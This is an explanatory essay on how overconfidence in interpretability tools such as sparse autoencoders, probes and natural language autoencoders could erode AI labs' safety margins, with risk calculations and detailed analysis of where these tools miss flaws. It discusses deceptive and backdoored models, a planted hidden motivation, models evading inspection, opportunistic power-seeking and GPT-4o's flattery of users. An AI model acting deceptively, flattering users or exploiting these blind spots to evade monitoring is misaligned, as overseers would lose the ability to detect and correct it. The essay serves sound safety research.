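# How overconfidence in interpretability tools could erode safety margins at AI labs

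## How readings of a model's internals enter safety decisions

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal representations and computations. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how such a model learns, but they don't specify what it learns, which is stored as numbers that no one can read like a program. So companies have mostly judged the safety of their models by giving them questions and tasks and examining the responses. Interpretability tools add evidence from inside the model, and that evidence has started to reach release decisions. In the post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that its researchers used one of the newer tools while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

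A lab might mistake a partial reading of a model's internals for proof that the model is safe, relax other precautions as a result, and end up with more risk than it had before it adopted the interpretability tool.

### What the tools read

A language model handles text in small pieces, roughly words. At each of its many layers, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece, called an activation. For example, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. The activation at the line break encoded the word "rabbit" before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers shifted that activation towards "mouse", the second line mostly ended on "mouse" or "house" instead, though they count only about half of their attempts as successful.

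Single entries in the list are hard to interpret because the same entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that they take to represent concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's presence predict the concept and that changing the feature change what the model does. For example, researchers found a direction in activations that they can strengthen or weaken to push a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues add that finding this direction does not rule out the possibility that the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

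A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Engineers train it to reproduce the activation as closely as possible with few features, and what it fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error. People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. One use of these features is to remove dangerous knowledge. In the PISCES method, researchers pick out the features linked to a subject such as biological toxins, then find and edit the parts of the model that write those features. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy on the unwanted subject fell to near chance while the model kept its general ability. They also warn that certain prompts may still retrieve some of the knowledge, with no sign that the removal failed.

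A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from cases with and without the property. They have used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that they had deliberately given a harmful behaviour that ordinary testing does not bring out. A probe takes little enough computation to run all the time, but it detects only what researchers trained it to detect.

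Features and probes concern what a model represents, while a circuit describes how it computes something. A circuit is a set of connected components inside the model that together produce a behaviour. The best-known one consists of two "attention heads", components that move information from one place in the text to another. They let the model continue a phrase the way it went earlier in the same text. Barez and colleagues sketch a safety use for circuits, in which a monitor pauses the model's output and calls in a person when it detects a feature for "explosives" activating one for "potassium nitrate".

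The newest tool in this group, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study together. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The text scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. In their tests, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The training does not directly reward true text, and the paragraphs sometimes contain invented details.

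The same tool helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA text repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. The reading gave them a lead they could check against other evidence. When a reading shows no problem, researchers have no such lead to follow.

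### Margins, layers and safety cases

A safety margin is the protection left over when one safeguard fails or one estimate proves wrong. Engineers design bridges to carry more than the heaviest expected load, and AI regulation now applies the same idea. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under it, a developer goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin included. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out everything it can do, and for protections that someone gets round or switches off. If testers find that a model falls just short of the skill needed to help with a serious cyberattack, any of these would be enough to close the gap, so the margin is too small.

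Part of the margin comes from having several safeguards, so that one can catch what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth, or layered safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than a hundred AI scientists and officials, uses it to organise the whole field of technical AI safety. Interpretability would be one layer. The others, any of which a lab could loosen, include:

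- behavioural testing, in which people put questions, tasks and deliberate attacks to the model;
- monitoring of what goes into a model and what comes out, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts;
- access limits, for instance opening a model to vetted users first and to everyone else later;
- isolation of test environments, which keeps a model under test away from the internet and from the lab's own systems;
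- waiting time before release, in which testers can go on looking.

A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An interpretability finding can be one of its premises. *The Singapore Consensus* expects mechanistic interpretability to help people discover properties of a system, but to help build safety cases only "if thorough enough".

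Examining one part of a model can be enough to find a flaw, but a safety case usually needs to show that some dangerous capability or intention is absent, and the strength of that claim depends on how much of the model has been examined. Behavioural tests are also weak here, since they can show that a capability is present but not that it is missing. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying absence among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed. This gives labs the strongest reason to want a reading that finds no problems when they need to show absence, which is also the claim that a partial reading supports least.

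Trimming a safety margin can still be reasonable in principle. *The Singapore Consensus* includes the hope that better measurement of AI risk will reduce the need for large safety margins. This seems right, because a margin covers uncertainty, and a lab that knows more may need a smaller one. But a lab that overestimates how much its uncertainty has fallen may trim the margin too far.

### From a reading to a higher risk

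Spelled out, the worry has four steps:

1. An interpretability tool gives a partial or wrong reading.
2. People take the reading as assurance that the model is safe.
3. The lab loosens another safeguard, or releases the model sooner.
4. Total risk rises, although the lab has added a tool.

An example with invented numbers shows how the last step can follow from the others. Suppose behavioural testing and monitoring each miss 20 per cent of dangerous flaws and fail independently, so 4 per cent of flaws get past both. Adding an interpretability check that independently misses half of all flaws lowers that figure to 2 per cent. If the lab then finds the check so reassuring that it drops monitoring, 10 per cent of flaws get through, compared with 4 per cent before it had the check.

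Under these assumptions, risk rises whenever the new check misses more than the safeguard it replaced. If the lab keeps all its existing safeguards, adding even a poor check does not raise risk in this calculation. If the check tends to fail on the same models that slip through behavioural testing, the result is worse than ten and could reach twenty.

Each step has to be studied with different evidence. The reading is the easiest to study, because researchers can test a tool without knowing how a lab makes decisions. They can measure how much of an activation it leaves out, compare it with simpler methods, or run it where there is nothing to find. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a partial reading, in which an analyst who has examined 30 per cent of a model's computations reports finding no circuit for deception, but the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. A reading can also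 be wrong when the tool scores well. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes probes that were highly accurate at telling apart types of reasoning inside a model, but whose accuracy came from differences in the format of the tasks.

Careful work can also produce incomplete explanations. Barez and colleagues recount attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks that had learned a type of abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the algorithm, a second team argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Frontier language models are far harder to reverse-engineer than these networks.

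An analyst might write "we found no deception circuit in the part we examined," which could become "there is no deception circuit" by the time it reaches the meeting that decides on release. The most direct evidence on whether people take such readings as assurance comes from experiments on users of explanations and automated aids. Judging whether their confidence is excessive also requires a standard for how much confidence the reading justified, which probability theory can supply.

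The best evidence that interpretability results lead labs to loosen safeguards would be a lab's own record that it dropped a precaution because of such a result. Less direct evidence, none of it about AI labs, comes from accident investigations in other industries and from field studies of risk compensation, in which people take more risk or drop other precautions because they feel better protected. Field studies that count injuries or deaths as well as behaviour can also address whether loosened safeguards lead to harm. An accident investigation can trace the whole sequence in a single case, but it cannot show how often that sequence occurs.

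Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the "most insidious risk" of mechanistic interpretability and class it as a current risk. Their examples of safety teams going wrong are hypothetical, so they illustrate the worry well but are not evidence that a lab has gone through all four steps.

### Two other worries

People become overconfident in an interpretability tool only if it works well enough to earn some trust. Nobody would drop a safeguard because of a tool that everyone knew to be useless. Some people do doubt that interpretability is of much use for safety, and there is some evidence for their view. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools that read activations gave AI agents no advantage over agents that saw only transcripts in predicting how a model would behave in altered situations. If interpretability tools were no more useful than that in general, it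 would make sense to spend the money elsewhere.

Anthropic had an auditor investigate a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The auditor uncovered the motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when other interpretability tools were available. That is a large improvement, but the auditor using NLAs still missed the motivation in at least 85 per cent of attempts. NLAs can be valuable, but an audit of this kind that finds nothing should offer little reassurance.

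The other worry is that models may learn to evade the tools. Barez and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable model might spread a computation across many components, or encode information in forms that resist analysis, so that better tools lead to models that are harder to inspect. Overconfidence can arise without evasion, as in the 30 per cent example, where the analyst has not looked at the rest of the model. A lab would guard against evasion by testing its tools on models and inputs built to defeat them. To guard against overconfidence, it would state how much of the model its analysis covered and keep its other safeguards until it had a better reason to drop them. Evasion would still make overconfidence more dangerous, because a tool would give the same clean reading for a model that had learned to evade it as for a model with nothing to hide.

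## How much a clean reading should lower an estimate of risk

A clean reading, meaning an interpretability check that reports no problem, is some evidence that a model is safe. How far it should lower an estimate of risk depends mostly on the tool's miss rate, the share of real problems it fails to flag. The reduction can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

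Suppose a lab starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. Its interpretability tool misses 40 per cent of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 10,000 models like this one, 500 would have the flaw and 9,500 wouldn't. The tool would pass 200 of the flawed models and 9,025 of the sound ones, so about 2.2 per cent of the models that pass would be flawed. A clean reading should therefore lower the lab's estimate of the risk from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent, a cut of a bit more than half.

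Now suppose the lab believes that the tool misses only 1 per cent of flaws. It would expect 5 flawed models to pass instead of 200, and would estimate the remaining risk at 5 in 9,030, or about 0.06 per cent. The true risk is about 39 times higher. The lab can't discover the mistake from the reading, because it is clean in both cases.

In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the check, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

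chance of a flaw after a clean reading = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With p and f both at 5 per cent, the formula gives:

| True miss rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean reading |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.55% |
| 40% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 3.7% |
| 85% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5.0% |

A tool that misses 95 per cent of flawed models and falsely flags 5 per cent of sound ones passes both equally often, so a clean reading should not change the estimate of risk. In Anthropic's test with a planted motivation, the auditor using NLAs missed it in at least 85 per cent of attempts. On these assumptions, a clean reading with that miss rate would lower a 5 per cent estimate to 4.5 per cent at best. The false-alarm rate has little effect here, since raising it from 5 to 20 per cent moves the 2.2 per cent estimate only to 2.6.

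An alarm from the same tool would be much stronger evidence. With a 40 per cent miss rate, the tool flags 300 of the 500 flawed models and 475 of the 9,500 sound ones, so an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to about 39. Researchers can then investigate whether the alarm was false.

A lab would have to do a lot of testing to justify believing that a tool has a miss rate of 1 per cent. The obvious method is to try the tool on model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. If the tool finds all of 20 planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent, the tool would have to find about 300 planted flaws without a miss. Even then, the result would cover only flaws like the planted ones, and flaws that arise by accident may be harder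 to find.

### Doubt about the tool itself

A lab is unlikely to be sure of its tool's miss rate, and a modest doubt can matter more than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. An expert's calculation of such a risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to add the case in which it isn't:

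P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. One in a thousand isn't a harsh assumption for the chance that an argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

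Suppose a lab is 90 per cent sure that its tool misses only 1 per cent of flaws, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the tool is useless for this kind of flaw. After a clean reading, it should estimate the risk at about 0.57 per cent, roughly ten times the figure it would get by ignoring that doubt. Improving the tool for the cases where it already works would barely help, because the risk would still be 0.52 per cent even if the tool missed nothing in those cases.

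When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that the true risk could just as well be lower than the estimate as higher. They also say that a second argument, independent of the one behind the estimate, reduces the doubt. For a lab, the second argument would usually come from another safeguard.

### Dropping the other safeguard

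Suppose the lab also has a behavioural monitor that misses 10 per cent of dangerous flaws. The interpretability check still misses 40 per cent, but the lab believes it misses 1 per cent. If the monitor and the check fail independently, 4 per cent of flaws get past both, while the lab thinks only 0.1 per cent do.

Someone proposes dropping the monitor because it costs money and slows work down. Without the monitor, 40 per cent of flaws get through, ten times as many as with both safeguards and four times as many as before the lab had the interpretability tool. But the lab believes the interpretability check misses only 1 per cent of flaws, a tenth of what the monitor missed on its own, so even careful people could defend dropping the monitor.

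The 4 per cent figure is too low if the two safeguards tend to miss the same flaws. Say that 8 out of every 100 flaws are hidden well enough that both safeguards miss them. Of the other 92, the monitor misses 2 and the interpretability check misses 32, so their overall miss rates are still 10 and 40 per cent. But nearly 9 flaws in 100 now get past both. At worst, the interpretability check misses every flaw the monitor misses, and 10 in 100 get through, the same as with the monitor alone. A lab that had only tested each safeguard separately couldn't tell which of these situations it was in.

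A tool that reads activations can miss the same flaws as a monitor that checks behaviour, partly because a model computes its activations in response to particular inputs. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception while people examine it. The model may never have encountered an opportunity to seize power, and so have no plan for one, but still take the opportunity when it comes. Until then, its outputs look fine and its activations may contain no plan.

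Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses that AI safety techniques share. They first imagined ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time. They then judged which of seven general conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making models safe. They found that the cheap training methods labs can readily add to their existing pipelines share almost all their weaknesses.

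Dung and Mai's example of an interpretability technique is representation engineering, which means controlling a model through directions in its activations, such as the one for refusal. In their table it is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions, so it should add real protection. But one of the two is a model learning to deceive early in training, before anyone applies the technique. The cheap training methods share that weakness, and such deception is the flaw for which a lab would most want an independent check. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They base it on reasoning rather than measured failures and leave out monitoring and safety testing, so it doesn't show how much an interpretability check overlaps with a behavioural monitor.

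### Why finding nothing tells so little

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued against the view, which he had once held, that interpretability could give highly reliable protection against deceptive AI. The argument for that view is that a deceptive model can give its testers whatever answers they hope for, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but complained that people who pointed this out weren't holding interpretability to the same standard.

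Nanda argued that interpretability tools miss things and that researchers can misread what they do find. Researchers have no correct answers about what a model is computing to check their findings against, so they measure progress with proxies of varying quality. Models also seem to have a long tail of messy rules of thumb and special cases alongside the tidy structure that makes good demonstrations. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the tidy part, but he couldn't be sure. To show that a model contains no deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, such as whether 90 per cent is enough or they need 99.99 per cent.

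So he was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, and thought that failing to show it would tell us little. In the calculation above, too, an alarm changes the estimate much more than a clean reading does. But how little a clean reading tells us depends on the tool's miss rate, and one from a tool that misses 40 per cent of flaws is still worth having. For deception, it's very hard to know whether a tool misses 40 per cent of cases or 95, because we can't check its readings against models we already know to be deceptive or honest.

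Some readers disagreed. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered roughly 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they set out to explain. Nanda added that a reconstruction might carry over things nobody had understood, for instance in the exact values of its features.

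Nanda still wanted to use interpretability as one layer among several, and Dung and Mai cite him for that position. Probes can screen everything and pass suspicious cases on to slower, more expensive checks. Researchers might also make behavioural tests more informative by altering a model's activations so that it doesn't treat them as tests. When a model does something strange, they can use interpretability to suggest explanations, then verify those by other means. Even a tool that misses a lot is useful in this role, as long as it misses different things from the other layers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, that safety needs a portfolio of methods and that he had come round to probes, which he finds boring but effective.

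He was less sure about the long run. He said that interpretability will never be truly reliable, but he called this a very strong claim and did not apply it to a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research.

Barez and colleagues explain how a team could do competent work and still become overconfident. In one of their hypothetical cases, an analyst has examined 30 per cent of a model's computations. If a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere, and the analyst catches everything in the part examined, there is a 70 per cent chance of missing the flaw, and a clean reading lowers a 5 per cent risk to about 3.6 per cent. In another case, a safety team picks the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team never examined features with harmless-looking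 labels, which can also contribute to deception.

Some inferences from a clean reading fail even where coverage is good. A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a model's activations closely without capturing how the model computes them, because a different computation can produce the same numbers. So finding no deception circuit in a simplified copy of a model doesn't show that the model itself has none.

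Researchers may also find a circuit that is sufficient to produce some behaviour on their test examples and take it to be the complete mechanism. The model may have other pathways to the same behaviour, or use different ones in unusual cases. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers reporting that they have completely removed a circuit for deception, when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

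A feature can have a clear, plausible meaning without the model using it the way the label suggests. Segerie made a similar point about a feature that appears to represent a gun, which might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns.

I think these inferences help explain how a lab could come to believe in a 1 per cent miss rate.

Close reconstruction, a circuit that works on the test examples, and a sensible label are all good results, but none measures how many flaws a tool misses.

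### Earlier warnings and the replies to them

Segerie warned in August 2023 that interpretability could create a false sense of control, because a little understanding easily feels like the start of a guarantee. He mainly criticized "enumerative safety", the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. He argued that the dangerous properties are abilities such as hacking or manipulation, which draw on many features that are harmless separately, so a model might be deceptive even if every feature on the list looked harmless. Sparse autoencoders later worked better than he expected, and he decided that calling the detection of deception "out of reach" had been a bit too strong. But he still couldn't see how to turn a list of features into an argument that a model was safe.

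Stephen Casper, another AI researcher, complained in 2023 that interpretability papers relied on hand-picked examples and treated hypotheses as conclusions. He also doubted that the field would get far in proving that a model would never do something, because tiny changes to an input often make neural networks behave in unexpected ways.

In 2024 Casper pointed to a case of overconfidence outside the labs, in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper partly blamed how Anthropic presented its research. Others replied that Anthropic's researchers had plainly said that much remained to be done, and that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for its own false statement. Either way, people were using partial progress in interpretability as an argument against safety rules. The case doesn't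 involve a lab dropping a safeguard, though, and the firm may have had its own reasons for wanting fewer rules.

Defenders of the field have mostly answered a different criticism, that the research isn't worth doing. In a comment on Segerie's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the wrong way to reason about new science, since breakthroughs open possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* addresses the claim that a model could hide deception so well that no analysis of its weights would ever reveal it. The post grants that this is probably possible in principle, but argues that networks produced by ordinary training are a special class and needn't contain anything so perfectly hidden. If that's right, miss rates can fall a long way, but that is no reason to assume they already have.

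In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to sceptics who think neural networks are too complex to understand. He argues that networks are closed systems that people built, and should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have still made progress in understanding. He also answers the claim that interpretability never improves anything by listing improvements to model design that came from studying how networks work.

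He concedes more about safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had analysed the model's internals to do so. Anthropic's later use of NLAs to explain Claude's Russian answers comes closer to what he was asking for. But there too, researchers already knew about the problem and were looking for its cause, which is easier than establishing that a model has no problem.

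Potts also asks what he would do if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. He would rely on a massive programme of adversarial behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects the behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them. If he is right, the monitor in the example above would eventually miss more than 10 per cent of flaws. A lab might then have good reason to rely more on its interpretability check, if it knew by then how often the check misses the flaws that behavioural tests don't catch.

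## What sparse autoencoders leave out of the model they describe

Part of an interpretability tool's miss rate comes from what its description leaves out. Researchers can measure much of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves out as reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the SAE's features fail to reproduce. A safety team that reads only the features does not see this part of the activation.

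Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the usual design. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

x is the activation, a list of d numbers, and z is a list of n strengths, one per feature. W_enc is a grid of learned numbers with one row per feature, and each row measures how far the activation points in a certain direction. ReLU turns negative results into zero, which switches most features off. W_dec has one column per feature, which is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The offsets b_pre and b_enc are also learned. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. Gao and colleagues used 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

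Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared size of the reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths. Engineers choose λ, the weight on this sum. A larger λ makes the list of active features shorter and easier to read, but it also increases the reconstruction error.

The penalty also makes concepts look weaker than they are. Suppose only one concept is present, with strength a, and its column in W_dec has length one. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a concept of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and a concept of strength 0.15 comes out as zero.

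Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. The TopK design that Gao and colleagues used has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. JumpReLU, another common design, has a learned threshold for each feature. But a short description has to omit something, so a weak concept can still fall below a threshold or rank just below the k strongest.

### Two scores and what they can hide

Researchers usually grade an SAE with two scores. Variance explained compares the error with how much activations vary in the first place:

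variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over many pieces of text, and x̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score zero.

Variance explained is an average, so rare concepts hardly affect it. Suppose a concept turns up in one piece of text in 100,000 and, when it does, shifts the activation by as much as activations typically vary. An SAE with no feature for that concept loses about 0.001 percentage points of variance explained. If the concept were sabotage, the score would look the same whether or not the SAE had a feature for it.

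The other score, loss recovered, tests whether the model still works when researchers replace its activations with the reconstructions:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Each L is the model's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the original activations, and L_zero is the loss when those activations are set to zero.

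Setting the activations to zero wrecks the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. The SAE then recovers 98 per cent of the loss. But prediction loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a rise of 0.2 can undo the gains from a large part of that spending.

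Gao and colleagues showed how large that part can be. Their SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by this measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the activations at just one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. The missing 1.8 per cent therefore included much of what the other 90 per cent of the computing power had added. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its abilities, since a model trained with a tenth of the computing power can still do a lot.

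Adding features to an SAE reduces its error, but perhaps only to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, and the fit was much better when the formula included a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 features active at a time, that term comes to about 18 per cent of the variance. This estimate is an extrapolation from one family of models and one design. They suggested that some of the remaining error might be unstructured noise, which would matter less for safety than missing concepts.

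### What is in the error

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. If the reconstruction error were mostly noise, it should have done little harm, so the result suggested that SAEs were dropping information the model uses.

The random changes turned out to be a poor baseline. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that when later researchers changed activations along the line between two real activations, instead of in an arbitrary direction, the gap disappeared. So SAE errors seem to do about as much harm as other changes in directions the model uses, which is still a reason not to treat them as noise.

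Engels and colleagues then looked for structure in the errors of existing SAEs for three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation and tested it on activations they had held back. It predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size and, depending on the SAE, 15 to 72 per cent of the error itself, which would not be possible if the error were pure noise.

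Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. When they trained new SAEs on that part, the reconstructions were worse and the features were harder to interpret. This unpredicted error still harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

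A larger dictionary therefore can't be relied on to reconstruct the inputs that a smaller one reconstructs poorly. Other changes may help more. Choosing the active features more carefully for each input barely reduced the error that persists in larger dictionaries, but using SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it further.

### Features with gaps

An SAE's features can also mislead people even when it reconstructs an activation perfectly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to mark a word's first letter, because the right answer is easy to check. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and activated on most such words, but not on "short", although the model could spell it.

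A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction had absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect mostly disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature.

The training loss explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If it uses one feature that points along both, the penalty is √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. So training tends to switch off the general feature whenever the specific one applies. TopK designs create a similar incentive, since using one active feature instead of two leaves more room for others.

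Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four known concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one concept appear only alongside another, the feature for the broader concept failed to activate exactly when both were present. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it.

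Missing a first letter is harmless, but the same could happen with a feature labelled "deception". If another feature covered false reports of test results, the deception feature might stay off for those reports.

Researchers have proposed designs that keep broad and narrow features side by side, which may reduce absorption. They can also detect absorption by comparing a feature with a probe for the same concept. But examples for training the probe are far easier to get for spelling than for deception.

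### Different runs, different dictionaries

SAEs trained on the same model can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions were similar enough.

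The SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Those for the much larger Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 features each, shared only 30 per cent. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the nearest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A safety team that trains one SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. An older design with the penalty described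 above gave more consistent results than TopK.

The best reply so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the others. Most features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group hardly ever did. Removing stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

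The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Taken together, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so the runs seem to have divided the same material into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs to build SAEs that had more stable features and explained about as much variance.

This makes instability less worrying for a general description of a model. It is less helpful to a team looking for a rare and dangerous concept, because the damage tests average over ordinary text, where such a concept would hardly matter. The main experiment also used a dictionary of about 16,000 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

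Longer training also increases agreement between runs. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, researchers trained SAEs on a small model that does arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than a thousand. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes cases where the error seemed to have settled while the dictionaries from different runs were barely more alike than random ones. A lab that stops training when the error levels off could easily stop too soon. It couldn't rely on sensible feature labels to detect the problem, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* shows that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often get label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real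 models.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to address this. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP, one of the model's processing blocks, and predicts the MLP's output using a small number of features. This lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another. In the comparisons that Barez and colleagues review, transcoders do at least as well as SAEs.

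In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended the idea to whole models by training transcoders whose features can contribute to every later layer. For a given prompt, they draw a graph showing which features influenced one another and the model's answer.

The features don't reproduce the blocks' outputs exactly, so the researchers add the differences to the graph as "error nodes". An error node influences other parts of the graph, but it has no inputs in the graph and nobody can interpret it. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which decide how information moves between words. The graph then necessarily matches the model's output on that prompt exactly, because the error nodes contain whatever the features left out.

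Without that correction, small errors at each layer add up to a large one by the end. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the average error to about 11.5 per cent using 10 million features. But when they replaced all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's predictions, the model's next piece of text matched the original's only half the time. They picked prompts on which the original model was right but not very confident, which made the test harder.

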